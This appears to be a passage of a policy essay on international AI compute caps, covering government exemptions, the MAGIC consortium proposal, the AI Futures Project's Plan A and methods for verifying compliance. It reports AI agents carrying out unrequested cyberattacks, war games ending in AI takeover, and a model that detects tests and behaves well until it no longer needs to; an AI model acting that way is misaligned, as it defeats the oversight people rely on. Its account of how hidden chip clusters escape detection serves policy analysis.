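The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, and so does a leader who can see a rival close behind. This weakens the hope that openness would calm a race between exempt governments. Extra teams usually add risk, but they can make the race safer if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then more likely to be a team that didn't need to cut corners. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

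The case for an exemption is strongest when a cap stops every company and exempts one government. That government has nobody to beat and so no reason to cut corners, and the risk in the model falls to zero.

Whether exempting two governments lowers the risk depends on how much they fear each other. In the version without information, five companies with an enmity of 0.3 have a 33% risk of disaster, while two governments with an enmity of 1 have a 50% risk. The exemption would lower the risk only if the governments' enmity was below 0.75. It may be higher, since governments have more to lose than companies do. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control. By comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the Manhattan Project's limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

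Even the case with one government offers limited reassurance, because the model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe if it goes slowly enough. If nobody knows how to do that, a government with no rivals could still cause a catastrophe. The government would also have to believe it had no rivals, and a suspected covert project could be enough to restart the race.

A project may not slow down when the race ends. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first. By the end of 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project when he learned this, but the work went on.

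### Whether restraint gives China the lead

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies "do not need a monopoly on AI" but must stay ahead. They expect authoritarian governments with the strongest AI to use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They also think such governments are more likely to have a catastrophic accident, because their officials hide bad news, as they did before Chernobyl. They add that if the race is close, democracies will feel pressure to cut corners too.

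The race model partly supports this last point. When every team knows every other team's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a larger lead means more precautions. But a Chinese lead would have the same effect, and a real government could use its lead to go faster instead of taking more precautions.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build more of the world's AI infrastructure, not to speed up AI as a whole. Their argument is therefore strong against a cap that only democracies kept, but much weaker against one that China kept too, because a shared cap wouldn't put China ahead. The United States would still give up more than China under a shared cap. It had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, while China had 14%. Under the cap, it could still use its extra chips to run models, but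 not to train larger ones than China's.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander answered a broader version of this argument. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he thought was worth a lead of one or two years. The safety laws then under discussion would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training, reducing the tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. Selling advanced Nvidia chips to China could reduce it to about twofold. Alexander complained that some of the loudest opponents of safety laws supported those sales.

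This reply works for the laws he had in mind, which mostly required companies to disclose their safety policies and test their models, but not for a cap. If the United States alone kept to 10²⁴ FLOP while China trained with 10²⁶, American developers would have a hundredth of the training compute. Alexander's better answer is that even the campaigners who want to pause AI mostly want China to pause as well.

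His estimate of the American lead also dates from 2025. If the lead has narrowed since then, it would be easier to lose, but the United States would give up less by trading it for a binding agreement.

Exempting governments makes the most sense if the United States adopts a cap without China. The United States could then stop its companies from racing one another while keeping one government project in the international race. But that project would have to be good enough to replace the whole American industry at the frontier.

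### How Washington and Beijing responded to calls for a slowdown

Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, less than two weeks before President Xi visited Washington. He argued that developers had to slow down, partly because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors. He also cited cyberattacks that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out without being asked. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

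Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that training would continue, so this is not a compute cap. Sam Altman and Elon Musk later endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

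President Trump responded the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He then posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted laboratories held accountable for what they built but also stressed staying ahead of China. Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) reports both statements.

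Beijing objected for a different reason. Besides calling for a slowdown, Amodei had asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's commerce ministry took the request as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering" but said all sides should work together on AI.

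The Trump-Xi summit changed little. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that it had produced "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI as it was (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The White House did announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). A treaty banning superintelligence would therefore have to define the word very carefully.

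None of these statements included a request for a military exemption. Neither government had accepted a limit on its companies, so there was no limit to exempt its armed forces from.

### An exemption for democracies only

Someone who trusts democracies more than dictatorships might want to exempt only democracies. China would then have to sign a treaty that let the United States, but not China, train the strongest models. China's reaction to Amodei's essay, which proposed nothing so one-sided, suggests that it would refuse.

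Countries have sometimes accepted unequal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan agreed partly because it couldn't afford to outbuild the Americans, and partly because the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific. The arrangement lasted until the mid-1930s, when Japan withdrew.

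China might accept a similar deal if it expected to lose an unrestricted race and got something valuable in return. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China made only 1 to 4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. But it generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity, and its government is spending heavily on chip factories. Alexander thought China expected to need about ten years to catch up in chips. It would have less reason to stay in an unequal treaty as it got closer to catching up.

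Democracies could instead make an agreement without China that binds their companies but exempts their governments, and use export controls to slow China down. China would be free to train whatever it could with the chips it had, so the exempt governments would still be in a race.

They would also have to decide which countries count as democracies. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, classifies India as an electoral autocracy, a label the Indian government rejects. A country's status can also change. If an exempt country elected a leader who dismantled its courts and free press, the other members could vote to end the exemption, but the leader would still have the model.

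## Exempting one joint project or raising the limit together

Governments have options between binding every state and letting each one exempt itself. They could give one international project the sole right to train above the limit, so that no single country has the strongest models. Or they could exempt nobody and raise everyone's limit together as researchers get better at making AI safe.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

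Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed creating the only laboratory in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which also appears in Miotti's treaty. Member countries would make cloud-computing companies refuse larger runs and would restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-member countries.

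The United States and China could found the consortium with a few other countries, and any country could join. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a large international staff would make secrets harder to keep, so they suggest that many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Staff would work in separate groups, on computers cut off from the internet. They would agree to background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for leaking secrets. The laboratory would be somewhere neutral, such as Singapore.

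MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for equally capable designs that they could prove safe. They would build stronger models only after finding one. If they couldn't find a proof, they would stop and wait for new ideas. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, twenty times the cap, so the researchers would probably need the exemption from the start.

The first products would be scientific discoveries, for instance in medicine, which cost almost nothing to copy, so every member could have them. General-purpose systems might follow and bring in enormous profits, which members would have to divide. Hausenloy and colleagues want a fair division but don't propose a formula. They also don't explain how members would vote or who would decide whether a system was safe. The United States and China hold vetoes over such decisions in the MIRI draft, and neither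 seems likely to join MAGIC without one.

### Joint projects that wouldn't be monopolies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, examines a looser arrangement. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could reinforce one another:

- national rules that require a risk assessment, and eventually perhaps official approval, before a very large training run
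- an international agency that checks whether countries enforce such rules
- an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that pass the agency's checks
- a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that trains frontier models itself

The first three would regulate large runs without giving anyone a monopoly on them. The partnership would begin as a pilot, grow in stages, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. That looks like a path to a monopoly among allies, with China excluded for at least some years. Belfield expects a joint project to be more legitimate and secure than one run by a technology company or a single country. It would also spread the cost. If past trends continued, a training run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and need tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

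*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from a group at Oxford that wants more competition, proposes that mid-sized "bridge powers" pool their resources to build their own frontier models, partly to protect their sovereignty. It puts the European Union's share of the world's AI compute at only 5%. The plan resembles Airbus, which European governments backed as a rival to Boeing. Under a compute cap, the partnership would need its own exemption, and it would be odd to grant one while refusing the United States and China.

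### If the models are dangerous, why let anyone build them?

Miotti's treaty doesn't mention MAGIC, and one reader replied that adding it would be a very bad idea. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is safe, the reader argued, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If models above the cap might be dangerous, they will be just as dangerous in an international laboratory. The reader also thought people could accept a ban with no exceptions, but not a rule that something is too dangerous for them and fine for a more responsible group.

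People have accepted that kind of rule for smallpox. In 1978 the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. Laboratories then destroyed or gave up their samples until only two, one American and one Soviet, officially kept any. The World Health Organization oversees their research. But scientists know how to contain smallpox, and they have a vaccine. Nobody has anything comparable for superintelligence, which is the main part of the dilemma.

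One possible answer is that a project with no competitors could take its time. *Taking control* (2023), which combines MAGIC with a global compute cap, relies on this argument. But as in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, taking time only helps if the researchers know which precautions work.

A better answer is that nobody knows where the danger begins, so one careful project could find out with less risk than many. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it begins somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A project increases its compute in small steps, and its tests have a 90% chance of giving a warning in time. Its risk of causing a catastrophe on the way to 10²⁵ is 20% × 10%, or 2%. If ten governments did the same thing separately, with independent tests, the risk would be

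20% × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 13%

This is a decent argument for allowing one exemption rather than ten, but a weak one for allowing any, because it depends so heavily on the tests. If the tests gave a warning only half the time, the joint project alone would carry a 10% risk. A model that detected a test might also behave well until it no longer needed to, in which case small steps wouldn't help.

Hausenloy and colleagues could also reply that MAGIC would do more than build bigger versions of today's models. An amount of compute that is dangerous in a poorly understood design might be safe in one that researchers understood. That is possible, but they concede that there is little evidence so far for safer designs. And governments that had paid for the laboratory and were waiting for its cures would be tempted to accept weak proof that a design was safe.

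MAGIC could even make the cap less effective. If its researchers found a way to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller model and the method leaked, outsiders could use it to build more dangerous models without exceeding the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with members, which would reduce the benefits of joining.

The dilemma is hardest to escape for armed forces, because no general would expect a laboratory shared with rivals to supply the best tools for fighting them. A health ministry that received MAGIC's discoveries, by contrast, would have little reason to train a large model itself.

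### A ceiling that rises for everyone

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, presents this course of action, called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that under the plan, the agreement starts in 2029 with a pause of about six months while both countries install monitoring equipment. Development then resumes slowly. Companies still train the models, and each government regulates its own companies, but everyone can see what the others are doing. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes the limit in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* as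 a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate.

In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as good as the best human experts. They keep it in guarded data centres and use it to work on alignment and other problems. If alignment remains unsolved, they can leave the ceiling where it is for as long as they like.

Plan A does almost the reverse of a compute cap, which limits compute while methods keep improving. It slows the invention of new methods and lets compute grow. Kokotajlo thinks that a larger version of a familiar model is only slightly riskier than the original, but that safety techniques that worked on the old model could fail on a completely new design. More compute would also help developers use a safe method even if it were ten times less efficient. Growth in compute is easier to reverse than the discovery of an algorithm, because governments can destroy chips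 but can't make people forget what they know.

But all those chips would make a broken agreement more dangerous. Suppose that in 2029 a company was a year away from superintelligence. If it had twelve times as much compute in 2033, and progress depended only on compute, it could get there in a month.

Each country would be able to shut down the other's new data centres. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. American chips might need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips a code from the United States. The countries could also build data centres in places where the other side could seize them without attacking the owner's homeland. Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones, though he isn't committed to either. If both countries used this power, data centres built before the deal would survive, leaving each country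 with roughly the compute it had in 2029.

Tom Davidson of Forethought prefers to ban new data centres and let methods improve, which is closer to an ordinary cap. If the agreement collapsed, countries would still need time to build data centres. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's proposal a very reasonable alternative.

The plan also requires developers to publish how they train their models, including the algorithms and the values they try to instil, but not the finished weights. This should let other companies catch up. Kokotajlo wants governments to be equally open, because otherwise a president could secretly order that the models be loyal to him. A defence ministry would therefore have no right to train in secret. Customers' conversations would stay private in principle, though critics worry that the monitoring could permit surveillance.

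### Why the ceiling would rise at all

The MIRI draft keeps its limit low, or lowers it further, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The AI Futures Project fears that such an agreement wouldn't last long enough. Alexander cites the US-Russian limits on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before Russia suspended New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran didn't last as long.

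The group doesn't expect its own deal to be very durable either. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the group's analysis gives the deal a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the deal would have about a 49% chance of avoiding both from 2029 to 2040, and about a 27% chance of avoiding both for twenty years. Given those odds, waiting for a perfect solution looks unwise.

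Another reason is that a legal project that kept advancing could stay ahead of a secret one running on hidden chips. Alexander reports an estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat. Kokotajlo accepts that the secret project would steal many of its ideas from legal projects, so the legal projects shouldn't advance too fast.

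Kokotajlo would lean toward a shutdown if he became convinced that agreements could hold for decades. He also disagrees with people at MIRI who, he says, expect officials to approve a model that only seems trustworthy well before anyone has expert-level AI that can honestly help with alignment. He shares some of this fear, and says his greatest concern is regulators approving something dangerous. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow Plan A. A ceiling that rises for everyone gives more people a chance to spot a mistake, but it doesn't escape the dilemma about MAGIC, because somebody still has to decide when the next model is safe enough.

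### Disagreements over the ceiling

The scenario gives an example of how governments would settle a dispute. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while it works. American officials think this is dangerous, because tests done before release would no longer show what the model could do later. Chinese officials think it is fine. The two presidents bargain, yell and threaten each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

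*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this isn't a procedure, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". International agreements usually narrow what governments can fight over and provide some way of resolving the remaining disputes, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is meant to. Plan A gives each country the power to cripple the other's economy but sets few rules for what happens before either uses it.

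A contributor to Plan A replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, and that even without one, openness and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present race. This fairly defends the outcome, but the critic was also concerned with getting governments to sign. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be accepting a definite new danger in exchange for protection from an uncertain one. The missing procedure may also be hard to supply, because a tie-breaking rule that suited one country would probably be unacceptable to the other.

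The obvious fix is to borrow the veto from the MIRI draft, so that a disputed method stays banned until both countries approve it. This lets the more cautious government decide. The scenario's version favours the bolder government, because a company can go ahead unless another government is frightened enough to make its own regulator stop it. For someone who thinks a single mistake could be fatal, the veto is clearly better, but a country could misuse it by calling a rival's method unsafe merely because the rival was ahead.

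The threat of destruction also gets weaker as the agreement succeeds, because countries come to depend more on their data centres. Suppose a country would lose 100 points if a rival's project ended in disaster, and 10 points if it stopped the project by a step that destroyed both countries' new data centres. It should take that step if the chance of disaster is above 10%. Several years later, when much of its economy runs on AI, it might lose 40 points with the data centres, and should act only if the chance is above 40%. A government could then get away with a project that gave everyone else a 30% chance of disaster. Davidson raised a version of this problem, and Kokotajlo agreed that a country might go ahead in the belief that the others wouldn't carry out their threat. He still thought the outcome would be better than an uncontrolled race, because governments would have had several more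 years to study the risks.

Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because radar can detect a missile, whereas the warning about a training run might come from experts who disagree with one another. The critic adds that a country might destroy everyone's data centres for an unrelated reason, such as needing them less than its rival does. Friedman similarly worries about seizures and false alarms.

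### Terms that both Washington and Beijing could accept

Friedman's main objection is that the United States and China could share a fear of AI and still disagree about how to divide power. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would hate. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Better inspections would help both countries verify a deal, but they can't resolve this disagreement over its terms.

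Suppose the United States insists on a lead of at least six months and China will accept a US lead of no more than three. No deal is possible. If both become more afraid of losing control, the United States might settle for two months and China might tolerate five, so any lead from two to five months would work. Kokotajlo is therefore right that greater fear could make an agreement possible, but only if it changes what each side will give up.

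Kokotajlo replies that the United States would keep its lead in compute throughout. This answer is better than it may seem, because countries with equally capable models can still differ in power. If the United States gave up its lead in model quality but kept roughly five times China's compute, it could still run roughly five times as many copies of an equally capable model.

China might object to that too. Alexander works out what would happen if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. After ten years the United States would have gained on China by a factor of about nine:

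(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

In the scenario, governments therefore also limit growth, to about one doubling a year. They would have to negotiate over factories and robots as well as AI models.

China may not want a deal. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders believe time is on their side, but may change their minds if they come to fear losing control of AI or realise that American compute will keep them behind. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics. Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China leads in batteries, electricity and industrial robots, and might not see an American lead of about eight months as a reason to accept such invasive terms. The reply is that this would weaken China's motive for a deal but strengthen America's, because whichever country is falling behind has more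 reason to want one.

Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should begin by regulating its own companies, perhaps by making them use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50%. He thinks China wouldn't gain much, because its developers learn so much from American ones. The United States could then ask China to match a limit that American companies were already following.

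Smaller countries would have less say. Kokotajlo says the US-China deal would grow within a year or two into a Consortium of most major countries, but admits that "we sort of handwave" their relative power. Alexander describes the countries other than the US and China as close to observers, who would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He doesn't consider their participation strictly necessary. This view underrates Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines needed to produce them. Friedman expects both to bargain hard.

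According to Kokotajlo, members of the group give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance. They have run about 100 war games, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. Around four ended with an international shutdown, a rogue AI at large, and the United States or China still running a small secret project. The games are mostly evidence of what the players find plausible, and in these few the players found it plausible that a great power would exempt itself from a shutdown.

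### One project or several

The proposals would leave the world with very different numbers of frontier developers.

| Proposal | Who could train the strongest models | Who would compete with them |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | One international laboratory | Nobody, if the ban held |
| Belfield | A US-led partnership with allies and companies | China, until it reached an agreement |
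| *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* | A partnership of mid-sized countries | American and Chinese developers |
| AI Futures Project | Companies in several countries, up to a shared ceiling | One another |

The safety argument for one project is that there would be fewer teams that could make a fatal mistake. A single project would also be easier to guard, though it would be a major target for spies. But Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Under Plan A, rival companies could study one another's published methods and would have a commercial reason to point out flaws. A single laboratory would have no such critics unless its members paid for them.

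Openness about research seems to matter even when a limit is in force. About ten of the war games began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, and on average they went much better than the rest. But in roughly two of them, according to 80,000 Hours, the players restricted compute without requiring this openness. They learned little about alignment in the years this gave them. A new administration then removed the limits, and AI took over. A simple compute cap could plausibly fail this way, though a game can't show how likely that is.

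A worldwide monopoly would end the race, but a monopoly of American allies would end it only among themselves. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought thought that merging the Western projects would stop Western companies from racing one another but might intensify the race with China. They tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

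That concern applies even more strongly to MAGIC, which would have no equal. If the host country or a faction of the staff seized it, no other project could resist. This is why Kokotajlo wants several companies in several countries to have similar AI. *Taking control* promises democratic oversight of MAGIC, but many of the governments overseeing it wouldn't be democracies.

More projects give more people the chance to attempt a seizure of power, so adding projects doesn't automatically make one less likely. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of having leaders who would try. If there were only one project, an attempt might succeed 80% of the time, for a total risk of 4%. With ten similar projects, there is a 40% chance that at least one tries, so the total risk is below 4% only if the others can defeat more than nine attempts out of ten. They might manage this if they noticed early, which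 is a good argument for Plan A's openness. But they might also join in, as in one war game where the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi.

Governments could also undo the spread of AI development across companies by taking those companies over. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government that believed in superintelligence would never leave it in private hands, and that American law already gives the government ways to take control. Each country would then have one developer, and the same officials would regulate it, run it and negotiate over the compute limit.

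## How other countries could check a government's compliance

If a government runs its country's only AI developer, nobody in the country is well placed to report that it has broken a limit, so other countries have to find out for themselves. This is harder than checking a company. A regulator that suspects a company can get a warrant, seize records and question staff under oath. But a government can keep foreign inspectors out, classify a building, prosecute employees who talk about what happens there, and use its intelligence services to protect the secret. For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats well-resourced governments, not companies, as the most likely to cheat.

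Inspectors would need to know whether a government had declared all the chips it could use for a large training run, and whether the declared chips were doing what the government said. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the methods in eight proposals and concludes that the search for undeclared chips would fail first as the compute limit got lower.

### Why a low cap is harder to check

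Real training runs fall well short of a chip's rated speed, so suppose that an H100 manages 40% of its 989 trillion operations a second. In 90 days, it would perform

(989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.08 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs about 325 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ needs about 32,500. Scher and colleagues make more optimistic assumptions, 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed, which would reduce the 325 chips to about 130.

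Fewer chips also use less electricity. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households (Parshall 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). The table applies the same rate to larger clusters. Its last column assumes all the chips are in one place and nobody is trying to hide them.

| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power, with cooling | What satellites could find |
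|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 0.5 megawatts | Probably nothing unusual |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 5 megawatts | Uncertain |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 53 megawatts | Most sites |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 530 megawatts | Nearly all sites |

The MIRI draft would require governments to declare any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cluster below the declaration threshold isn't much use for breaking the cap by itself. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover almost no private individuals.

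The 16-chip line sets what governments must declare, but inspectors can't reliably find clusters that small. Scher and colleagues think finding a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy. They aren't sure about 1,000 chips and expect it to be hard below 100. A government could therefore hide a few hundred chips with little risk of being detected by satellite, so inspectors would have to rely on records and people instead.

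### Chip records and the register

Inspectors could start counting advanced AI chips at the factories, because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the main processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Under the MIRI draft, monitors would follow every new chip from the factory to its installation in a declared data centre. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

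Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the remaining 4.5 million belong to smaller companies that researchers could identify, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. If a million of these were as fast as H100s, they could complete about 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each in 90 days. The chips without known owners are surely not all in one place, but a small percentage error in the count could conceal a very large project.

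Production records are least reliable when the government under suspicion controls the chipmaker. As China's chip industry grows, more of the records on its chips will come from companies that answer to the Chinese government, so foreign monitors would have to be inside the factories.

Each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find its clusters above the 16-chip threshold, move them into declared facilities, and hand over a register. Large data centres could stay where they were, in private ownership. The register would list the chips' locations, number, connections and, where available, serial numbers. The government would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The register would make inspectors' work much easier, because a chip found outside its registered location would be evidence of a violation even if nobody could prove what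 it had been computing.

Chips could also help confirm their own location. A server sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 methods by how close they are to use. Chip registries and the software version of this location check are both in the "near-term" group, which means they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

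### Satellites and electricity meters

Data centres are recognisable from above mainly by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large chillers that look unusual for a building of its size. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

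The 10,000-chip figure is based on this single test, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. It also applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide, and a government that is cheating would hide its site. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out that a government could hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity meters can detect much smaller clusters. AI chips in training run day and night, while most businesses use far less power when they are closed. Parshall found that only 6 of 796 measured buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts had a nearly constant load, and concluded that a meter serving only a 16-chip cluster would be easy to flag. In British Columbia, the electricity company BC Hydro compared readings from different parts of its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing power, and reduced the thefts by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that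 each site used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster.

However, BC Hydro was using its own meters and working with the local police. A government could find a company's undeclared chips the same way if it accepted the loss of privacy, but foreign inspectors would need the suspected government to give them the data. Surveillance flights would also require its permission, so satellites are the only one of these methods that a rival can use on its own.

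### Routine visits and challenge inspections

Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use. Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and install cameras to check that nobody removes anything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that security cameras are already standard in data centres.

The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A country with credible information about a site asks the Executive Council to approve a visit. If the Council agrees, the host government must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting country must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

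The United States and China could each apparently veto an inspection on its own territory. Even without the veto, 20 inspections isn't many. Parshall estimates that a search of the United States for clusters of the size the MIRI draft covers would often need about as many inspections as the federal workplace-safety agency carries out, roughly 30,000 a year. Chinese officials could not inspect the Pentagon on the scale that American officials could inspect American businesses.

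Challenge inspections are useful mainly when somebody already has a good idea where to look. If intelligence agencies had narrowed the search to 200 equally likely sites, 20 inspections would have a 10% chance of including the right one. If they had narrowed it to 40, the chance would be 50%.

### Evidence of what the chips are running

Inspectors also need to know that declared chips aren't doing a forbidden training run. One approach is for the operator to log every job and for inspectors to check enough of the log to show that the remaining chip time is too short for such a run. Reaching a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so inspectors would have to account for about 97% of them. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.7%. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, the smaller data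 centre couldn't exceed it in 90 days, whatever it ran.

Inspectors could check the log by rerunning a sample of the jobs. They could also look for implausible entries, such as an AI company claiming to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations. Automated classifiers can help tell training from other work by its use of power and data. Ansari reports that some have been 95% accurate in cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator trying to fool them.

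Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering queries does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting chips in small groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could still run existing models but would be inefficient at training a large one together. Better methods for distributed training would weaken this restriction.

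A government is unlikely to let foreigners read its intelligence agencies' logs. A possible way around this is to give inspectors only hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would record a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The operator could monitor the device's connection to the inspectors to make sure nothing else got out.

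Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to produce the matching data at a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to them. If 0.1% of the operator's records were false, the chance that 3,200 random picks would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The secure facility would be harder to build, because both governments would have to trust it. The design works only at a declared site where inspectors know there are no other connections.

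The strongest evidence would come from the chips, through meters that count operations or cryptographic records of what each chip has trained. Ansari says both still need research and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, plus another 4 years before enough chips have the new features. Even if chipmakers started now, enough chips would not have them until 2032 at the earliest. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably alter a few chips by hand, but Ansari thinks it could not afford to alter thousands. The meters therefore don't need to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find.

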